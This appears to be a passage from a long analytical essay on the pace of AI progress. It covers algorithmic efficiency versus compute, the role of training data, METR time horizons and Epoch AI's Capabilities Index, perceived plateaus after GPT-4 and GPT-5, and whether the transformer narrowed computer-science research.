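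*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the difference with two equations. Economists usually model ability as A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. An extreme alternative is

ability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, ability is 100. Raising only A to 100 changes nothing, because the smaller number is still 10. If T then also rises to 100, ability rises to 10,000. In this model, a better method doesn't increase ability until the compute it needs is available.

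The paper claims to show conclusively that the usual model is wrong. That seems too strong for language models, because applying the evidence to them requires a lot of extrapolation.

### How reliable is the 72%?

The experiments took three days on eight older NVIDIA chips. To reach 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their lines to about 100,000 times the compute of their largest runs. A small error in the slope becomes a large error at that distance. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the estimated total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Varying the gap less carefully gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million times.

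The main conclusion is more reliable than the exact total, because the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in all these cases. But the test assumes that the lines stay straight. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, and nobody has put comparable effort into LSTMs. With better settings, large LSTMs might do better than the line predicts.

The models also read only 128 tokens at a time. LSTMs do worst on words that come late in a long passage, so the experiments may have understated the transformer's advantage.

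The study leaves out post-training and stops at 2023, before reasoning models. All its models were trained on the same web text, so it could not measure the value of better data. For that, it relied on an earlier comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

### The case for data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that this missing part is the largest. He compared Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), and described their architectures and training methods as practically identical, though Qwen3 performs far better. He attributed this almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which contain huge numbers of artificial maths, programming and multiple-choice exercises.

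He likened this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores during the twentieth century. A child whose parents have prepared them for an exam since birth will outscore an equally gifted child who has never seen one. By the same reasoning, Llama 2 would probably do better than Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those.

He also pointed to spending on training data, saying that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that produce it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers.

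Beren presented little detailed evidence and admitted that his case was "theoretically just vibes". The Qwen3 comparison also doesn't hold compute constant because, as he notes, Qwen3's dataset was bigger as well as better. As a cleaner test, he proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

An experiment published in September 2026 did roughly this for the years 2019 to 2025. The researchers chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year, then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, a re-creation of the web pages used to train GPT-2, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages. The researchers compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy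 tests, mostly multiple-choice, because losses on different datasets can't be compared fairly.

With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data were worth 12.0 times more compute than the oldest, and the newest recipe 3.7 times more. In logarithms, data account for about two-thirds of the two gains combined:

log(12.0)/(log(12.0) + log(3.7)) ≈ 66%

Multiplying the two gains would give a total of 44 times. But when the researchers measured the newest recipe and data together, they found a gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. So the savings partly overlap here too, even though the researchers concluded from the test scores that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent.

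How much better data helps depends on the test. Models trained on The Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, perhaps because multiple-choice questions in ordinary English don't test knowledge of patents. The advantage may also shrink as models grow, because a larger model has more room for useless text and can learn from more text than strict filtering would leave.

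The researchers warned against concluding that work on models had mattered little. Much of that work was meant to keep larger training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A change that keeps a run of 10²⁵ FLOP from failing may save no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the run would have succeeded anyway.

This result is compatible with Gundlach's. The 2026 experiment starts from GPT-2, so its comparison excludes the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Both studies found that later changes to the transformer saved only a modest amount of compute at small sizes.

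### How fast is the overall trend?

These estimates cover different periods and parts of training, so one would not expect them to agree.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 times | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Pretraining, compared with LSTMs |
| Small-scale experiment, 2026 | 1.57 times | Pretraining, 2019–2025, including data |
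| Dario Amodei's guess, 2025 | 4 times | Improvements at leading companies |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 times | All training, including post-training |

Anson Ho gives the last figure in his essay for Epoch AI, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. He settled on a higher rate than in his 2024 paper partly because of newer comparisons of released models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes one such comparison by grouping models of similar ability and looking for those that needed less compute than any before them. The results Ho lists from such direct observations range from 2 to 400 times a year.

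He is suspicious of his own estimate of 10 times a year. It implies that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, was about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs don't look that different to him. He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements explain part of the gap, but he isn't sure they explain all of it. He favours data as the explanation for the most recent gains, because abilities have kept improving without much growth in training compute.

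*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, suggests that some estimates count the same progress twice. Suppose a company's chips spend 60% of their capacity on useful work. The company buys more chips, communication between them becomes harder, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then raise it back to 60%. The company might report this as a 1.5-fold improvement in its methods, but an outsider would already have counted that gain as growth in compute.

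The same essay tries to break down a real saving. Andrej Karpathy's small model nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The essay's rough guess is that this 600-fold saving came from

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better methods) × 2.5 (faster code) × 8 (better data)

These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that modest improvements in method could together produce a large gain in training efficiency.

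### Rare large ideas and many small ones

The evidence supports part of phdead's argument. Changes to the transformer since 2018 have saved little compute compared with the transformer itself. Gundlach's team estimates a factor of 2.6, the result of the 2026 experiment was 3.7, and the guess in the February essay is about 10. Of the two large changes, only the Chinchilla correction came after GPT-3, and it accounts for 16% of the estimated total.

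However, the transformer's large gain depended partly on smaller ideas. Its advantage reaches a factor of hundreds or thousands only in very large training runs, and engineers needed many minor inventions to make those runs work. A measure of training compute captures almost none of these inventions' contribution. It also misses the benefits of FlashAttention, which saves time without reducing the number of operations, and instruction training, which makes a model more useful without lowering its pretraining loss.

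Improvements in data are harder to classify as either new ideas or additional inputs. Filtering web pages with a trained classifier is an invention, while paying experts to write exercises is closer to buying more of an input. Progress looks like rare jumps between long slow periods if we count only new architectures, but steadier, especially since 2019, if we also count new ways of choosing and producing data.

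The next large idea may also be hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method could do worse than existing ones in small experiments and still beat them at a larger scale. Many other ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5. A research group without much compute can therefore easily reject a good method or promote a useless one.

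Enlarging a network during training may be another such idea. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports that it makes the network's loss fall faster as compute increases. The paper's 7.4-billion-parameter model matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of tests with about a twentieth of the compute. Newer training text may explain part of that difference, but the transformer was so valuable because it made loss fall faster with compute, and most earlier changes to its design did not do this.

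## Have model abilities improved more slowly since GPT-3?

The best measures show a slow period after GPT-3, but it lasted only about a year, after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Abilities improved much faster from late 2024, which suggests that researchers had not run short of ways to improve models. It is harder to say whether abilities now improve faster than they did between 2017 and 2020, because no good measure covers the whole period since 2017.

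Most tests are informative for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. Two measures cover a longer period. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests, but it follows the leading models only from GPT-4 onwards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its series goes back to 2019, but GPT-2 is the only model in it from before GPT-3, and one model isn't enough to show how fast abilities were growing at the time.

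### Time horizons

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the results become a time horizon:

1. Skilled people attempt each task. The geometric mean of their successful times is usually the task's length.
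2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length.
4. The length at which the curve falls to 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an invented model with h = 2 hours and β = 1, the formula gives:

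| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

A horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

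The people METR timed had about five years of relevant experience on average, but they were new to each project. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone familiar with the project might finish the same work much sooner.

### How quickly horizons have grown

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the record horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had reached a horizon of about 110 minutes.

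Later estimates show faster growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the larger set of tasks that METR adopted in early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
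|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Since 2024, with the larger set of tasks | About 110 days | 10 times |

The rates are uncertain because only a few record models come out each year. METR, for example, thought the doubling time in 2024 might have been as short as four months. But none of the estimates suggests that growth slowed after the early years of the series.

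The 80% horizon has also grown, from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026, according to a METR chart reproduced in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by the technology writer Naam. If "a few" means three, that is about 12 doublings in six years.

### Why the latest horizons are unreliable

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) had reported in February that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data to find where success falls to 50%, so one more failure could move the estimate by hours.

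Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, reports results on a new set of tasks, some of which would take people far longer than the old ones. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

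The human times are another source of error. METR treats each of them as exactly known, although some come from a few attempts or from an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error in these times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. This would hardly affect the doubling time, since growth from 2.3 hours to 4.6 is one doubling, just like growth from one hour to two. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could change more if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

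Equal growth in horizons may not mean equal growth in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The AIs found tasks that took people 30 minutes hardly more difficult than tasks that took 2 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This suggests that some of the earlier growth was less impressive than it looked. It doesn't account for the recent acceleration, because o3's horizon was already past this easier range.

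### How Epoch AI's index works

The Capabilities Index gives each model one score based on many tests, even if no model has taken all of them. The method resembles the one that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index of maths tests:

chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

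θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a model's ability equals the difficulty, it has a 50% chance.

Suppose a is 1 and three models take two tests:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken |
| B | 90% | 10% |
| C | Not taken | 50% |

A's ability equals the difficulty of the easy test. B scores 90% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one, so its ability is 2.2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2.2 units below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 4.4 units harder than the easy one. C's ability equals the hard test's difficulty, so C is 4.4 units more able than A, even though A and C never took the same test.

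Epoch AI sets this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A point has no meaning of its own. Naam reports a rule of thumb that a model's 80% time horizon doubles with every five points.

### The slow year and what followed

The table shows some of the models that held the record in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Date | Model | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
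| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | Fixed |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | Fixed |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
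| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The yearly rise before and after mid-2024 is

- GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 a year.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 1 September 2026: 32.5 points in 2.20 years, or 14.8 a year.

The record rose about five times faster in the later period, but the earlier rate depends on GPT-4's score, which is quite uncertain. The earlier rate would be about 7 points a year if that score were at the bottom of its interval, and zero if it were at the top.

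Epoch AI gets a smaller difference by separating two kinds of model. Its trend line rises by 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and by 14 for reasoning models. By Naam's rule of thumb, 14 points a year would double the time horizon about every four months. This matches Newsroom America's doubling time, but the rule comes partly from the same models, so it is not an independent check.

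The newest reading is a record 174 in late 2026, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's trend line reaches only about 168 in mid-November, and 174 is at the top of its 90% prediction interval. Globaia's figures need some caution, since it gives GPT-4 a score of 122 in March 2023, while Epoch AI gives that score to a version from June.

### Was the acceleration real?

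In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the pace of improvement had changed on four measures of model ability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results on each measure, from a straight line to a curve that shoots up to infinity, and checked how well they predicted later results. The Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and the index of maths tests all showed strong evidence of acceleration, while the fourth measure did not. Progress was best described by giving reasoning models a separate straight line, which started with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models.

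The fourth series, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions companies haven't been training them for. The series also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

All three series that sped up concentrate on programming and maths, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that harder-to-check abilities may not have improved as much. *METR Time Horizons* expected improvement to slow even in the measured abilities in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large part of companies' compute budgets, much as growth slowed after language models used up the earlier overhang. The index shows no such slowdown up to the summer of 2026.

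### When people saw a plateau

The record on the index rose most slowly in the year after GPT-4, by 0.3 points in 11 months. Most of the well-known warnings that existing methods were reaching their limits came before or after this period.

| Warning | Record at the time | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| phdead's essay, 2022 | Before the record series | — |
| Reports of modest gains from larger models, late 2024 | 136.6 | 153.1 a year later |
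| Disappointment with GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 162.5 a year later |
| Sutskever's interview, November 2025 | 153.1 | 162.5 nine months later |

The warnings of late 2024 came just as progress was speeding up. They may still have been right, because they were about pretraining, and the new gains came largely from reasoning training. Sutskever also didn't claim that abilities had stopped rising.

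### How long hard tests last

Hard tests now challenge the best models for a few years at most. Models nearly solved the MATH benchmark within about three years of its release. METR introduced its time-horizon measure in March 2025, and 14 months later the strongest models it tested were too capable for its tasks to measure well.

Scores can also jump within a single generation. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete paid freelance projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the company's new model scored 41.3%, while no other model in its comparison scored above 21.3%. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, about five months after Fable 5.

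These examples show that progress is fast, but they are poor evidence that it is getting faster. The people who write a test choose how hard to make it, and developers can train their models on similar problems. Epoch AI says the main limit on its study was the shortage of tests covering a long enough range of models.

### The disappointment with GPT-5

GPT-5's launch in August 2025 did more than any other launch to spread the idea that progress had plateaued. Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, writes that the gains over its predecessor were marginal and that many users found it worse to talk to. Critics including Gary Marcus and *New Yorker* writer Cal Newport saw it as a sign that progress was slowing.

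The measures support part of this complaint. GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points more than o3-pro on the Capabilities Index, and its time horizon was about 25% longer than o3's. However, the size of the improvement depends heavily on which model GPT-5 is compared with.

| Compared with | Months earlier | GPT-5's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 2 | 2.5 |
| o3 | 4 | 2.9 |
| o1 | 8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 21.2 |
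| GPT-4 | 29 | 23.8 |

Nine other models held the record between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If companies had released none of them, the public would have seen the record rise 23.8 points in one day. By Naam's rule of thumb, that corresponds to a time horizon about 27 times as long. Instead, the record rose in ten steps, the largest of which was 6.6 points, and people had got used to each model before the next one arrived.

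OpenAI published results for all eight sizes of GPT-3 at once, 15 months after GPT-2. If it had instead released a slightly larger model every two months, GPT-3 might well have seemed like one more small improvement.

Wildeford argues in *GPT-5* that shocking the world became harder after GPT-4, although o1 and o3 did so by introducing reasoning before answering. He describes most other releases as incremental. That is a fair description of the individual releases, but a series of small improvements can add up to as much progress as one large improvement.

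Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI draws its trend lines through the record models, so periods with many releases carry more weight than periods with few. It repeated the analysis with estimated values for the days between releases and still found the acceleration.

Landymore writes that in the November after GPT-5's launch, Google's Gemini 3 models restored some confidence. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, still saw "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", but thought it more likely that progress would continue.

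### Faster, but without large jumps

In the month GPT-5 was released, Greenblatt judged that progress in 2025 had been about 50% faster than the historical average, with time horizons doubling every 135 days instead of every 210, but had involved no very large jumps. He had thought that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by then, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and training models much larger than GPT-4. GPT-5 reached less than a third of that.

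He also noted that o3 alone might explain the faster rate. In that case, progress would have jumped once and then returned to its usual pace. He expected fairly steady improvement and now considered AGI before 2029 much less likely.

This is a good argument against a sudden takeoff, but it doesn't show a slowdown. The one-time boost also looks less likely now, because the record score on the Capabilities Index rose by 12.5 points in the ten months after GPT-5, close to the average rate since mid-2024.

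### Pretraining almost stood still

The evidence of stagnation is stronger for pretraining, the stage that produced GPT-3's gains. In 2026, OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text before any post-training. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though the models came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 did better, but only because it was larger. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

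In those years, the doubters were largely right that scaling up GPT-3's recipe had stopped producing leaps at OpenAI. But the highest score on the Capabilities Index rose by almost 29 points over the same period, so models can become much more capable even when their ability to predict text changes little.

The figures start to improve again with GPT-5.3, and Zvi calls the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap. But between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which may make the older figures hard to compare with the newer ones. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute, suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text.

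### Naam on work inside AI companies

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. He estimated that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that benchmark scores are rising quickly but thinks they are weak evidence of how models perform in real work.

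In November he added data from inside two companies. AI succeeded 80% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google, or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the Capabilities Index and METR's horizons were 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap exists because METR timed people who didn't know the project, and an expert might work up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave the estimates three or four times longer.

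If the gap were constant, performance on real work would lag behind the benchmarks but improve just as fast. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months. But Naam also claims the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) give a more mixed picture. They show how often agents completed research tasks on their own:

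| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula converts these to rough horizons. In March, the odds of success were 0.30 for tasks of about 2.8 hours and 0.15 for tasks of about 5.7 hours. Doubling the length halved the odds, so β is about 1 and the 50% horizon is 2.8 × 0.30 ≈ 0.84 hours. The same calculation for October gives a β of about 0.66.

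| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The agents' 80% horizon barely rose in seven months, as Naam says, but their 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's trend. One explanation is that agents fail some short tasks because of vague instructions or broken tools, which a more able model can't always overcome. The calculation uses only two points for each month, and the 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they lie far below the task lengths OpenAI listed. OpenAI also estimated the success rates itself.

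### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and reported in November that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

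This result includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi acknowledges that with public models alone, one could argue that the rate didn't change apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos. Naam attributes the acceleration partly to Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explained much of it.

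Anthropic also made METR remove some of the evidence before publication, so outsiders can't fully check the result. For public models, further acceleration is still uncertain because the index rose at a steady rate until the summer of 2026, and Globaia's reading of 174 is only one data point.

### Test scores and usefulness

METR rejects the idea that its chart shows AI may soon replace a large part of office work, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says many people who share the chart imply this. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that are hard to score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when the scoring considered the work as a whole.

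The difference can be large. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work, because success is difficult to define or slow to appear.

This supports the view that headline scores exaggerate what models can do, but it doesn't show that usefulness has stopped growing. METR found similar exponential growth in other areas, including self-driving and using a computer, though from very different starting points and with less reliable data. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily. At public prices, the median researcher's use in October 2026 would have cost $2,400 a day, 62% more than in September. In a survey, the median researcher was willing to give up 30%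 of their team's compute to keep the best agents for three months.

Ordinary users may notice much less of this improvement. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but thinks that for most everyday purposes it won't be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model. Someone who mainly asks for recipes and short emails could therefore conclude that AI has stalled, even while the best score on freelance projects nearly doubles.

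## Has the transformer's success made new ideas rarer?

Models can keep improving for years on existing ideas, so new ideas could be growing scarcer even as test scores rise. Lu and colleagues think this is happening because each AI breakthrough attracts so many researchers that the field uses up the variety the next breakthrough would have to come from. They mention Tasmania, whose people lost bone tools and fishing in the millennia after rising seas cut the island off from Australia. In models of cultural change, such losses happen when people have too few others to learn from. AI has plenty of researchers, but Lu and colleagues worry that too many of them work on the same thing.

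There is fairly strong evidence that computer science has become more concentrated since 2017, but weaker evidence that new ideas have become rarer or that the transformer is responsible.

### How concentrated is attention?

Lu and colleagues scored the words in each paper's abstract, giving higher scores to words that were common in that abstract but rare in others. They kept the ten highest-scoring words as keywords for the paper's subject. For each year, they counted how many papers had each keyword, then measured how unequal the counts were with the Gini coefficient, which economists often use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all of the total count.

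With n keywords sorted from the rarest to the most common, and x₁ to xₙ as their counts, the formula is

G = 2 × (1x₁ + 2x₂ + … + nxₙ)/(n × total count) − (n + 1)/n

Suppose there are 40 papers with one keyword each:

| Keyword | Even split | Less even | Least even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Databases | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Robots | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Language | 10 | 18 | 21 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.25 | 0.325 |

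In the "less even" column, the weighted sum is 6 + 12 + 30 + 72 = 120, so G = 240/160 − 5/4 = 0.25.

The real coefficient stayed near 0.26 from 1990 until 2017, even through the excitement over AlexNet, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. In the example, moving three of the 40 papers to the leading keyword produces a change of about that size. So computer science has narrowed noticeably, but most of its variety remains. Citations also became more unequal, with their coefficient rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

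The break in 2017 appears whether the researchers keep five, ten or fifteen keywords per paper. Word counts can become more unequal as the number of papers grows, because common words have more chances to repeat. But the coefficient was flat before 2017, even though computer science was growing then too.

The timing fits the transformer less well than it seems to. The transformer came out in mid-2017 and BERT more than a year later, so neither can have influenced most papers from 2017. Lu and colleagues plot three-year averages, which can make a change seem to start earlier than it did. Or the break may have come from deep learning in general, which was already spreading.

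The coefficient covers all of computer science, so it doesn't show whether AI research itself has narrowed. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. That growth could make the discipline's keywords more concentrated even if AI researchers were working on as many different things as before.

### Who moved into AI?

Lu and colleagues also labelled each researcher in each year as belonging to AI, systems (such as networks, databases and security) or theory, depending on where most of the researcher's papers fell. They found 918,862 changes of label, 54% of them into AI.

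The figures cover about 494,000 moves into AI and 424,000 other moves since 1990. AI gained more researchers than it lost in every year of that period, so the movement began long before the transformer. The labels also overstate how often people change direction, because an author who publishes mainly on systems in 2018, on AI in 2019 and on systems again in 2020 counts as having moved twice. The AI category includes face recognition, recommender systems and fuzzy logic, so researchers who move into AI may not be working on transformers.

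Lu and colleagues describe the typical migrant as a mid-career researcher, but they find that the probability of moving peaks 31.8 years after a researcher's first publication, when the researcher is probably in their fifties. Each additional year a researcher stays in one area lowers the odds of moving by about 18%.

This movement may have weakened peer review. Conference reviewers rate their confidence in their own judgement, and the average rating fell from 3.9 to 2.9 out of 5 between 2017 and 2025. Lu and colleagues suggest that large numbers of newcomers have become reviewers and that many papers now use AI methods their reviewers don't know well. However, all the reviews in their data from before 2021 come from one conference, ICLR, and most of the other 44 venues appear only in 2023 or later, so the change of venues could explain part of the fall.

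### How new ideas rose and fell

Lu and colleagues treat nouns as ideas. They count an idea as dead if it stays below their ten-paper threshold for three years, though it can become active again later. An idea is active in a given year if it has ever met the threshold and is not dead.

The share of new ideas rose sharply and then fell after both AlexNet and the transformer. The transformer's first effect was apparently to increase the supply of new ideas, which is hard to reconcile with simple stagnation. AI's lead over the rest of computer science in new ideas widened with each breakthrough, while the other fields fell below their pre-2012 level. If the transformer did make new ideas rarer, it may have done so mainly outside AI, by drawing people away from systems and theory.

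A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer new ideas. A hundred new ideas are 10% of 1,000 ideas in use but only 5% of 2,000. Lu and colleagues therefore also looked at the total number of active ideas. They fitted it with an S-shaped curve that ecologists use for animal populations, which grow quickly at first and then level off near the number their environment can support. Late in each cycle, the formula allows the number to fall below the curve:

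active ideas = S-curve × e^(−d × years since the decline began)

For example, if the curve has levelled off at 10,000 ideas and d is 0.03, about 9,100 are left after three years.

By this measure, each breakthrough raised the number of active ideas to a new high, but the declines that followed grew steeper, from modest after AlexNet to severe after the transformer. Since 2022, the number has begun to turn down before reaching a new high. Lu and colleagues conclude that the cycles are getting shorter and that the ideas from each breakthrough run out faster than those from the one before.

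This comparison rests on very little data. The full formula has six adjustable numbers, and the AlexNet cycle, from 2012 to 2017, provides at most six yearly values. Such a curve can fit almost any series that short. The period after 2022 is even shorter. The data end in December 2025, and an idea has to meet the threshold in the following year too, so the last year the researchers can measure properly is 2024, two years after ChatGPT. They acknowledge that this period is too short for a firm conclusion.

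They found a similar pattern in structural biology, which studies the shapes of molecules. New ideas peaked as cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules, became a standard method. They were already declining when the journal *Nature Methods* named it Method of the Year in late 2015. Because the technique came out of universities, the cycle doesn't seem to depend on a few companies setting the agenda. But a dominant method can evidently also revive old ideas. AlphaFold later produced a smaller peak in new ideas but a strong rise in active ones, probably because it let biologists return to old problems they had nearly abandoned.

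### Are nouns a good measure of ideas?

The count misses new ideas that have old names, such as "attention" and "diffusion", and it would have included "COVID" as a new idea in 2020. Lu and colleagues found the same cycles when they used phrases instead of single nouns. Using phrases helps to catch names like "diffusion model", but it doesn't keep out terms from the pandemic.

The count also doesn't show how a paper uses an idea. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) was more careful. It classified a paper as studying BERT if the researchers adapted the model or investigated how it worked, but not if they only compared their own model with it. A thousand papers that each use a transformer as a tool for a different problem would look like convergence in a count of words, although they might contain many different ideas.

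A more direct test would be whether concentration delays the next breakthrough. Lu and colleagues list three breakthroughs, from 2012, 2017 and around 2022, so the wait didn't get longer when concentration increased after 2017. But if only new architectures count, there has arguably been no breakthrough since 2017. Three dates are too few to decide between these readings.

### Is research getting harder everywhere?

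Economists had found signs that ideas were becoming harder to find well before large language models. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split progress into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Their best-known example is Moore's law. Keeping up the usual doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, productivity per researcher falls to an eighteenth of its earlier level.

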